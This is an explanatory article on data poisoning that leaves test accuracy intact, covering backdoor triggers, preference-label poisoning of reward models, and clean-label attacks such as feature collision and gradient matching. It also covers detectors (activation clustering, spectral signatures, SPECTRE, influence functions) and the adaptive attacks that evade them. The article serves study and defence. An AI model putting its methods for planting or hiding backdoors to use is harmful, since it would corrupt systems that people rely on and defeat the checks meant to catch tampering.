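# Detecting data poisoning that leaves test accuracy intact

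## Why poisoned data can leave test accuracy unchanged

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change what the trained model does. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. It also lists a few cases from outside the laboratory. Attackers sent millions of emails meant to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, and Microsoft took down its Tay chatbot in 2016 after Twitter users corrupted it in under a day.

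Developers rely heavily on clean-test accuracy, the share of correct answers on held-out data the attacker has not touched. If poisoning makes a model worse at everything, a developer who watches the ordinary performance figures will usually notice. An accuracy-preserving attack is harder to spot because it makes the model misbehave where the attacker wants, and can do a good deal of harm, while leaving clean-test accuracy about where it would have been.

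### How training data shapes a model

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, each labelled with one of ten classes, such as "frog" or "truck". A classifier trained on it is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns each photograph into a probability for every class. A loss function measures the classifier's error, which is higher when the labelled class gets a lower probability. The training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates a small change to the parameters that would lower the loss on that batch, makes the change and moves to the next batch, usually passing through the data several times. It never checks that a label is true or that a photograph is genuine. If 250 training images pair some odd detail with the label "frog", learning that association lowers the loss, so the model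 will tend to learn it.

Large language models go through more training stages, and an attacker can target any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it still predicts tokens, but on a much smaller set of example responses that show how an assistant should answer. Preference training then teaches it which of two acceptable-looking answers people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes a newer stage of reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check.

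The raw material of preference training is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses and a label saying which response is better. In the usual method, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers first train a reward model on these pairs. The reward model gives each response a score r. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

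P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Only the gap between the scores matters. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the other, the probability it assigns to that choice is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Training therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, even when a flipped label marks the worse response as chosen. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to increase those scores. A fault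 that poisoned labels cause in the reward model can thus affect a language model that was not trained on those labels.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. As *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) explains, it trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, but a response's score is how much more probable the language model makes it than a frozen earlier copy did.

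### What an attacker can change, and to what end

Some attackers can only add examples. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume an attacker who has never seen the victim's training set and leaves poisoned examples where the developer will collect them. This is realistic for data from the web. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a collection such as LAION-400M (40,000 of 400 million image-text pairs) by buying expired web domains that the collection still pointed to.

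Other attackers can edit the inputs but not the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared threat service and antivirus tools then label it. This produces a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example still has a label that fits it. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) describes these attacks as harder to carry out but also harder for a person reading the data to notice. They are harder to carry out because the ordinary content of each example already predicts its label, so the model relies less on whatever the attacker added.

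An attacker may instead control only the labels. This could be a paid annotator who compares chatbot responses, or anyone who bribes one. A reviewer can see that a picture of a truck labelled "frog" is wrong. But Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that manual screening cannot reliably catch a dishonest preference, since the annotator may just hold an unusual opinion.

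Many attackers in the research literature can do several of these things at once. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, classifies most backdoor attacks as ones that change inputs and labels together or fabricate whole examples. Whatever attackers can change, they have a budget, the poison rate, defined as the share of the training data they have altered or added. *Diversity Matters* (2026) expresses the budget as a count, the poison rate times the number of examples, rounded down, so a rate of 0.5% on 50,000 images allows 250 poisoned ones.

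What the attacker knows also matters. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* knows nothing about the victim's model or training procedure, while *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes the attacker knows everything, including the parameter values at each step of training. A detector that works against an attacker who is unaware of it may fail once the attacker knows about it.

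An attacker can pursue any of four aims while test scores stay good. The first is a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a pattern, word or topic. The second is one chosen prediction, such as getting a single known file classified as harmless. The third is to change the model's behaviour on a subgroup of inputs, such as photographs of one kind of vehicle, which doesn't require a trigger. The fourth is a general leaning. For example, a language model may describe some company slightly more favourably across many conversations.

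### The arithmetic of a clean test

Jagielski and colleagues separate two quantities that a single accuracy figure runs together. Target damage is the rise in the model's error rate, compared with a model trained on clean data, on the inputs the attacker cares about. Collateral damage is the same rise on everything else. If targeted inputs make up a share w of the test set, then

loss of test accuracy = w × target damage + (1 − w) × collateral damage

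A careful attacker keeps collateral damage near zero, so only the first term remains, and w is usually tiny. The table assumes a clean test set of 10,000 items.

| Attacker's aim | Test items that could expose it | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | None, since no clean item contains the trigger | 0 |
| One chosen prediction | One at most | 0.01 points |
| Subgroup making up 0.5% of the data | 50 | 0.5 points |
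| General leaning | None, if the test only marks answers right or wrong | 0 |

Researchers report the attack success rate alongside clean-test accuracy. This is the share of test attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. A backdoored model can score 95% on clean images and also produce the attacker's chosen output 95% of the time when the trigger is present. The developer sees only the clean score, because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger.

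The subgroup attack is the only one of the four that must noticeably lower test accuracy, and the drop can be small. Jagielski and colleagues added 126 poisoned points to a CIFAR-10 training set of 25,000 images and raised the error rate on one subgroup to 74%, while accuracy on other data remained similar to a clean model's.

A developer might not notice a half-point drop in test accuracy, because a gap that size between two models could come from the random seed alone. The seed is a number that fixes the random starting parameters and the order in which training examples arrive. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) trained the same CIFAR-10 network with 500 different seeds. The average accuracy was 90.70%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and individual runs ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*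 (Jordan, 2023) repeated a better CIFAR-10 training setup 60,000 times and found a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, with 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

A developer who had trained dozens of clean models and knew their average accuracy would find a run half a point below it suspicious, since that is two and a half to three standard deviations. But developers usually compare one run with one other run. Both carry noise, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.2 to 0.3 points, and a half-point gap is only slightly unusual. A developer whose only dataset is the poisoned one has no clean run to compare with.

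Jordan also found that most of the noise comes from luck with a finite test set, and that the networks hardly differ in real quality. Networks that did well on one half of the test images did no better than average on the other half, and fully trained networks make their mistakes on different images almost independently. A much larger test set would shrink the noise enough to make a half-point loss visible, but it would not reveal the source of the loss. Breaking the score down by subgroup does better, because 50 images that the model gets entirely wrong are obvious when they are scored together. The developer may not know which 50 to group, however, because Jagielski and colleagues can pick their subgroups by having a program cluster similar images, and such a cluster need not match any category the developer has thought to check.

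Language-model benchmarks are often even noisier. Lambert reports that repeated evaluations of the same trained models had a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 1.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Scores also vary during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) recorded a range of 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a school-science test, across the last 30 saved versions of one small model. Retraining adds more variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice as large. On a benchmark like that, poisoning could lower the score by a couple of points and be indistinguishable from normal variation between runs.

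### What a defender has to work with

If accuracy will not reveal the attack, a defender has to look elsewhere, and what is available depends on when the search happens.

Before training, a defender can try to remove poisoned examples from the data. According to NIST, most methods for doing this assume that poisoned examples differ from ordinary ones in some way a program can measure. These methods work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data. One early method adds an example to the training set, checks whether the model's accuracy falls, and removes the example if it does. This is a sensible defense against attacks that lower the model's overall accuracy, but it provides very little evidence of an attack that leaves accuracy intact.

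After training, the defender can also inspect the model, which may be all a company has if it downloaded a model someone else trained. Some methods search for a small pattern that reliably pushes every input into one class, which would suggest a backdoor. These searches generally assume a particular kind of trigger, often a fixed pattern, and NIST warns that they have trouble with triggers spread across the input or tied to its meaning. Other methods compare the model's internal workings with those of models known to be clean or poisoned.

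After an incident, the defender has at least one observed failure, which narrows the question from whether anything is wrong with the data to which examples produced that output. NIST calls tracing a failure back to its source "poison forensics". One tool for this is influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one training example were given more or less weight. The drawbacks are that the harm has already happened and that the developer must have kept the training data.

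A small sample of trusted clean data helps at any of these moments. *SAGE* uses similarity to verified examples to clean the rest of the data. Min and colleagues assume a small trusted set of preference pairs and look for training pairs that make the reward model do worse on it. They stress that the choice of trusted examples is crucial. For example, a set of good short answers can expose labels that reward length for its own sake. A defender therefore needs some idea of the attacker's target, since trusted examples unrelated to it may give no signal.

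### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned training examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean ones it flags. Both rates can look excellent even when most of the examples it flags are clean, because clean examples vastly outnumber poisoned ones.

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 examples, of which 250 are poisoned, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 225 of the poisoned examples and about 2,490 of the 49,750 clean ones. Of the roughly 2,700 flagged examples, about 8% are poisoned.

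Whether 8% precision is good enough depends on how the defender uses the flags. It is about sixteen times better than picking examples at random. If clean data is plentiful, the defender can delete everything the detector flagged, lose 5% of the clean examples, and train on the rest. Twenty-five poisons remain, and whether that is enough for the attack to work depends on the attack. If people must review the flags, they will read about twelve examples for each poison, and they will need some way to recognise it, which may not exist for clean-label examples and preference labels. For half the flags to be right at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.45%.

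The number of flags is also poor evidence that an attack took place. A clean dataset of this size would produce about 2,500 flags, and the poisoned one produces about 2,710. If the detector's false positive rate were actually 5.4%, a clean dataset would also produce about 2,710, so the defender would have to know that rate to within a few tenths of a percentage point to tell the two cases apart.

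At lower poison rates, a larger share of the detector's flags are false. At 0.01%, the share an attacker could have poisoned through the expired domains, the same dataset contains five poisoned examples. The detector would flag four or five of them along with about 2,500 clean examples, so about one flag in 550 would be correct.

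## A patch trigger in an image classifier, and detectors that look for outlying representations

Training a large neural network could take weeks in 2017, so many developers paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a network that someone else had trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked what a dishonest supplier could do to a customer who checked the network only on held-out data.

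BadNets tested a poisoning attack on a network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The attack copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and added them to the training set. The paper tried all 90 ways of passing one digit off as another. The error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. When the bright pixel was present, the network gave the false label at least 99.9% of the time.

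The next experiment used 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the poisoned images of stop signs were labeled "speed limit".

| Network | Clean-test accuracy | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square sticker | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb sticker | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower sticker | 90.2% | 93.7% |

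The network with the flower backdoor scored slightly higher on clean images than the honestly trained one. The bomb backdoor lowered accuracy by 2.9 points overall and by 12 points on speed-limit signs, and a customer might have noticed the drop if they had an honestly trained network for comparison. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

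The attacker in *BadNets* runs the training and can change its settings or set the parameters by hand. A defender can do little against someone with that much control. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a malicious trainer can make a backdoored model look exactly like an honestly trained one. The detectors below assume a weaker attacker, who supplies some of the data while the user does the training. The user can then inspect both the data and the trained network. Gu and colleagues had already found evidence of the backdoor in one traffic-sign network, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present.

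### Two groups inside one class

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, before assigning it a class. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) argues that a poisoned network assigns a stickered stop sign and a real speed-limit sign to the same class based on different features, so their representations should differ.

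In activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class, the defender then reduces each example's activations to ten numbers and splits the examples into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class is poisoned, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poison. Their relative size helps a little, since clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split 85/15. But a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71/29, much like a clean one. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters separate, was at most 0.11 for clean classes. Eight of the ten poisoned classes scored at least 0.13, but the other two scored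 0.10 and 0.09.

The most reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then have it classify the excluded images. Clean images mostly keep their existing label, while poisoned stop signs are mostly classified as stop signs, which also shows the defender the class they came from.

When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the digits, clustering the network's representations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. They considered how an attacker might evade it and saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", though they called for further work. However, their tests were fairly easy, because poison made up at least 10% of the data or class under attack.

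### The spectral test and its threshold

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, worked with smaller amounts of poison. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, each with a small coloured mark. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and collect the representations r of all the examples in one class.
2. Subtract the class average r̄ from each, so that they are centred on zero.
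3. Find the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, ((r − r̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons the defender thinks likely.

The defender repeats this for every class and retrains on what is left. With 500 poisons, at most 7 remained in any of the eight main attacks. With 250 poisons, none remained in four of the eight attacks, and 57 remained in the worst case. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one point of the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake. Applying the method directly to the pixels did not work.

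Whether the method succeeds depends on v. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class. With 250 poisons among 5,000 clean images, ε is about 5%, although the poisons are only 0.5% of the whole dataset. Let δ be the distance between the average poisoned representation and the average clean one. Tran and colleagues derive the covariance of the mixture, in which the gap between the two averages adds ε(1 − ε)δ² to the variance along the line joining them.

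Now let λ be the largest variance of the clean representations in any direction. Suppose that clean representations vary little along the line towards the poison, and that the poisoned ones are about as spread out as the clean ones in other directions. Then v points towards the poison only if

ε(1 − ε)δ² > λ, which means δ > √λ / √(ε(1 − ε))

Here √λ is the standard deviation of the clean representations along the direction in which they vary most. The shift must exceed 4.6√λ at 5% poison and 14.2√λ at 0.5%, which is about 25 images in the class. If the shift is below the threshold, v follows some ordinary variation among the clean images, such as pose or background, so the method removes the most unusual clean images.

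Tran and colleagues report enough statistics to check this for two attacks with 500 poisons. Poisons then make up 9.1% of the class, which puts the threshold at 3.5√λ. The reported singular values and shifts in the class average imply that δ was about 4.0√λ for planes labelled as birds and 5.6√λ for cars labelled as cats. Both attacks were above the threshold, but not by much. With 250 poisons the threshold rises to 4.7√λ, so the plane attack would fall below it if its shift stayed the same. That attack was in fact the worst case at 250 poisons, the one with 57 surviving poisons.

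The method still caught 193 of those poisons, so the threshold isn't a sharp cutoff. If the poison's direction overlaps with the direction in which clean images vary most, v will be a blend of the two and pick up some of the poison.

The method's formal guarantee requires a much larger shift: δ² must be at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of both groups in every direction. At 9.1% poison, the shift must be at least 8.1√λ. Neither attack reached this, so the guarantee doesn't explain why the method worked on them.

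### Rescaling the clean data

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that poisoned images commonly differ from clean images in a direction where clean images vary very little. The difference is large compared with the clean variation in that direction, but the spectral method compares it with the variation in the direction where clean images vary most.

SPECTRE first projects the representations of a class onto fewer dimensions, because 5,000 images are too few to estimate a covariance in 4,096 dimensions. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust estimator, designed to stay accurate when a small part of the data is corrupt. Next, it whitens the data, rescaling it so that clean examples have the same variance in every direction. Finally, it gives each example an outlier score that puts most weight on directions where the whitened data still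 varies more than clean data would. The score doesn't rely on a single direction, because varied triggers can spread the poison over several.

Whitening changes the threshold by replacing λ in the inequality with s², where s is the clean standard deviation in the direction of the poison. If s is a quarter of √λ, a shift of about 1.1√λ is enough at 5% poison, and a shift of 3.5√λ is enough at 0.5%, as long as the estimate of the clean covariance is good.

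Hayase and colleagues compared the three methods on a CIFAR-10 attack with a one-pixel trigger. The table gives the attack success rate after applying each defence and retraining the model.

| Poisoned images | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 82.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

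With 125 poisons, using either of the two older methods was worse than using no defence. The spectral method deleted clean images and kept the poisons, which then made up a larger share of the class.

Whitening with the robust estimator caught 124 of the 125 poisons, while whitening with the ordinary covariance caught 51. Poisons increase the variance in their own direction, so ordinary whitening shrinks the difference the defender is looking for. Keeping 20 dimensions in every case missed all the poisons in at least one attack, so SPECTRE tries many numbers of dimensions and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score. It finds the attacked class in the same way, and it chose correctly in every experiment where the attack success rate was above 33%.

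### Attacks that reduce the separation

All three methods assume that poisoned and clean examples have separable representations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave an early sign that this assumption can fail. It tested the spectral method on a backdoor whose poisoned images were neither mislabelled nor visibly marked. There were 100 poisoned images among 800, and the researchers specified which class to search. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the method flagged was poisoned.

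Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, then designed attacks to remove the separation without controlling training. They added the trigger to extra images but kept the true labels. A network that relied on the trigger alone would get those images wrong, so it has to use the trigger together with the rest of the picture. The triggers in the training images are also faint or partial, and they vary from image to image. The attacker uses the full-strength trigger only on the finished model, where it is strong enough to overcome the effect of the correctly labelled images.

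They tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, alongside an ordinary patch and an ordinary blended trigger (a faint picture laid over the whole image). The table gives true positive rates and includes SCAn, a 2021 method that tests whether the representations in a class look like one group or two.

| Detector | Ordinary patch | Ordinary blend | Adaptive patch | Adaptive blend | False positive rate |
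|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–7.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 4.2–4.5% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–3.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 0% | 6.9% | 0.2–0.5% |

Even against the ordinary patch, spectral signatures flagged about 2,100 clean images along with 147 of the 150 poisons, because the method takes a quota from each of the ten classes. SPECTRE, which searches only one suspected class, flagged all 150 poisons and roughly 100 clean images. Against the adaptive patch, SPECTRE found no poisons, and the attack success rate after retraining was 94.8%. Clean-test accuracy was 91.5%, half a point below that of a model trained without poison.

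The threshold helps to explain why these attacks work. The correctly labelled images reduce δ, the varied triggers spread the remaining shift over several directions, and using few poisons keeps ε low. Qi and colleagues found that none of these is enough alone. SPECTRE still caught 84% of the poisons in an ordinary blended attack that used only 50, and 67% when the attackers used the varied triggers without the correctly labelled images.

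Evading detection also makes the attack less effective. In the adaptive blended attack, adding 150 correctly labelled images cut the success rate from 89.0% to 76.5%, and using 450 cut it to 56.5%. The attacks became much easier to detect at around 1,000 mislabelled images, because the network learns a strong signal for any pattern that common. Even with 150 correctly labelled images, the best dividing line, found using the true poison labels, still partly separated the poisoned and clean images. A defender doesn't have those labels, but a detector that made better use of the representations might still detect the poisoning.

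Published detection rates also transfer poorly between settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compared defences on CIFAR-10 with 750 mislabelled images, 1.5% of the data, that carried a small trigger. That many should be easier to detect than 150. Yet the attack success rate was 87.7% after SPECTRE and 73.8% after spectral signatures, compared with 87.9% with no defence. The two groups used different networks and triggers, and it's unclear which difference matters. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on training sets compressed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE worked on a dataset of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on another image dataset.

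Researchers have also tried these detectors on language-model training text, preference data and source code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack on code models had a 100% success rate, even at a 1% poisoning rate. Based on the results, a developer could prefer the poisoned model to the clean one.

### Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

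One response to the adaptive attacks is to stop relying on representations. Khaddaj and colleagues do this, but first argue that no detector can work without some assumption about the data or the attack.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added. A cat in a hat is a plausible image with a correct label, so it's hard to say why a detector should flag it. Some triggers also arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer". If planted and natural features affect the model in the same way, a detector can separate them only by assuming something about how they differ.

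An attacker who added cats in hats and a photographer who happened to like them could produce the same set of files, and a detector that examines only the files must give the same result in both cases. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) offers some experimental support. The paper reports trigger patterns that worked on models nobody had poisoned. When images carrying those patterns were mixed into clean ones, the silhouette scores of activation clustering did not distinguish the mixed sets from the clean sets.

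But the argument applies in full only when the attacker's data could plausibly have occurred naturally. The original *BadNets* data could not have, because honest annotators don't label stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever there is a sticker on them. To detect that attack, it is enough to assume that most labels describe their images, which is roughly what the retraining check in activation clustering does. So no detector can be universal, but a detector for a particular kind of attack can still work if its assumption holds.

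Khaddaj and colleagues choose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an image. Let g(k) be the average margin by which networks favour the given label on images with the feature, when k of their training images have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of images. The argument for it is that a working backdoor must go from failing on triggered images when k is zero to succeeding when all the poisons are present, so s(k) must be large for some k in between. Also, if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

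That last step is weak. A defender has reason to care more about a planted trigger than a natural feature, because an attacker knows about the trigger and intends to use it. A natural feature may also be useful, since a network uses the look of tennis balls to recognise them. An attacker can also settle for a weaker trigger, as in the adaptive blended attack, which succeeds 76.5% of the time. The experiments tested eight attacks but none of the adaptive ones, which deliberately weaken the link between the trigger and the label.

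To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, the researchers trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used these networks to estimate how much each training image affects the result on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another and removed the top-scoring 10% of the data, or 20% in one case. The attack success rate fell below 4% in all eight attacks, including four in which every label was correct. Clean-test accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, far more than the poisoning had lowered it.

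The assumption failed in one of the eight attacks, which poisoned 5% of the dataset, or 2,500 images. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the networks to learn the trigger fully, so one more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Large amounts of poison can therefore defeat this method, whereas the spectral method has trouble with small amounts. The researchers fixed the problem by training on random 30% subsets instead. They could spot the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a real defender would have to try several subset sizes, and each set of 100,000 small networks took about a day on 16 graphics processors.

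## Correctly labelled images that misdirect one prediction, and tracing them by influence

An attacker who wants only one wrong prediction needs neither a trigger nor a false label. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker slightly alters some of the training images so that the system will pass one particular bag as safe. Human reviewers look at every image and label it correctly. The system does well in all its tests and seems to work until it classifies that bag as safe.

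The main attacks of this kind date from 2018 to 2020. They gave researchers a reason to develop methods that trace a bad prediction to the training examples that caused it.

### Feature collision

Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish, t, and the attacker wants a network to call it a dog. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start with an ordinary picture of a dog, b, and search for an image p that minimises

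‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

where f(p) is the network's representation of p. Minimising ‖f(p) − f(t)‖² makes the image resemble the fish to the network, and β‖p − b‖² keeps it looking like the dog to a person. A reviewer labels the result "dog", correctly. During training the network has to put p among the dogs, and since the fish has almost the same representation, it usually ends up there too.

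They first tried the attack on a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only its last layer on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. One poisoned image was enough to misdirect the prediction in all 1,099 attempts, each with a different target. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. But this setting strongly favoured the attacker. The earlier layers were frozen, so retraining couldn't undo the collision, and the last layer had more weights than there were training images, so it could fit every one of them.

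A single poisoned image failed when all the layers were trained. The early layers changed until the network again represented that image like ordinary images of its own class, while the target's representation stayed the same. To prevent this, the attack used about 50 poisoned images made from different pictures, each blended with a faint copy of the target. On CIFAR-10, poisoning roughly 0.1% of the data this way made a network call a chosen bird a dog about 60% of the time. The network still started from pretrained weights rather than being trained from scratch.

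### Gradient matching

*MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues then found a gradient-based method that needs much less computation. The gradient of the loss on an example, written ∇L, lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient.

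If the attacker could add the fish to the training set with the label "dog", its gradient would teach the network the mistake directly. A reviewer would notice that, so the attacker alters some correctly labelled dogs until their combined gradient points the same way. The quantity to minimise is

1 − cos(∇L(fish labelled "dog"), Σ ∇L(altered dog labelled "dog"))

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker calculates the cosine on their own network and relies on the match carrying over to the victim's. The table shows how often the victim's network gave the target the attacker's label. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

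| Victim | Poison rate | Largest change to a pixel | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 16 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 8 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 1% | 8 | 8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 8 | 80% |

The VGG11 result is low because the attacker prepared the poison on a ResNet-18, a different design. Preparing it on six networks of three designs raised the figure to 35%. The ImageNet result comes from only ten targets.

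On CIFAR-10, clean-test accuracy was about 92.2% without the poison and 92.1% with it, a smaller gap than a change of random seed often produces. Filtering outliers hardly helped either. In a test with 2,000 poisons, 248 of the 500 images the filter removed were poisons, compared with 200 expected from random removal. The defence that did reduce the attack's success rate, adding noise to the gradients during training, lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in bringing that rate below 15%.

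### Deriving the influence function

Once the bag has gone through, the defender can look for the training images responsible. Deleting each image in turn and retraining to see whether the prediction changes would take 50,000 training runs for 50,000 images. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a technique from statistics that uses a single trained model to estimate how each deletion would change the prediction.

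1. Training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. At a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. Give one training example, z, a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves to θ + Δ, where the gradient of the new total must be zero again.
3. Let H be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how its gradient changes as the parameters move. For a small move, the gradient of the average loss goes from zero to about HΔ. The extra weight contributes about ε∇L(z). So HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
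4. Moving the parameters by Δ changes the loss on a test example by about ∇L(test)ᵀΔ, the sum over all parameters of slope times movement. Substituting Δ and dividing by ε gives

influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Deleting z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the estimated change in test loss is the influence times −1/n. An example with positive influence raises the test loss.

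A small example is a spam filter with one parameter, θ, that gives a message with x suspicious links a probability σ(θx) of being spam, where σ is the logistic function. The filter learns from 20 messages. An attacker has labelled one of them "not spam", although it is spam and has two suspicious links. The loss is lowest at θ = 0.693.

Let p be the probability the filter gives to a message's recorded label. The gradient is −x(1 − p) for messages labelled spam and +x(1 − p) for messages labelled not spam. H is the average of x²p(1 − p), which is 0.327. The test message is spam and has two links. The filter gives it an 80% chance of being spam, so its loss is 0.223 and its gradient is −0.4.

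| Training message | Number | p | Gradient | Estimated change in test loss if one is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, spam | 10 | 67% | −0.33 | +0.020 |
| One link, not spam | 5 | 33% | +0.67 | −0.041 |
| Two links, spam | 4 | 80% | −0.40 | +0.024 |
| Two links, labelled "not spam" | 1 | 20% | +1.60 | −0.098 |

For the mislabelled message, the influence is −(−0.4 × 1.6)/0.327 = 1.96, so the estimated change in test loss from removing it is −1.96/20 = −0.098. It is clearly the most harmful message. Retraining without it lowers the test loss by 0.096, very close to the estimate, and raises the filter's probability for the test message from 80% to 88%.

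Neural networks break the assumptions behind this. Developers rarely train them all the way to a minimum, and H may not have a usable inverse. Koh and Liang add a correction to H and calculate H⁻¹∇L(test) without writing out H, which would have a row and a column for each parameter. Estimated and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86 on a network that had not finished training, but that network had only 2,616 parameters.

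Koh and Liang also used influence functions for an attack, choosing imperceptible changes to one of 1,800 training images. They flipped the prediction on 57% of the test images they targeted. Shafahi and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate on the same dog-and-fish task.

### Why raw influence scores miss poison

The mislabelled spam message was easy to trace partly because the filter fitted it badly. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which was 0.8. If a model has learned an example so well that p is 99.9%, the factor is 0.001, and the influence score shrinks with it. Models often fit poisons this well because poisons come in groups that push the model in the same direction, and training quickly lowers the loss on all of them.

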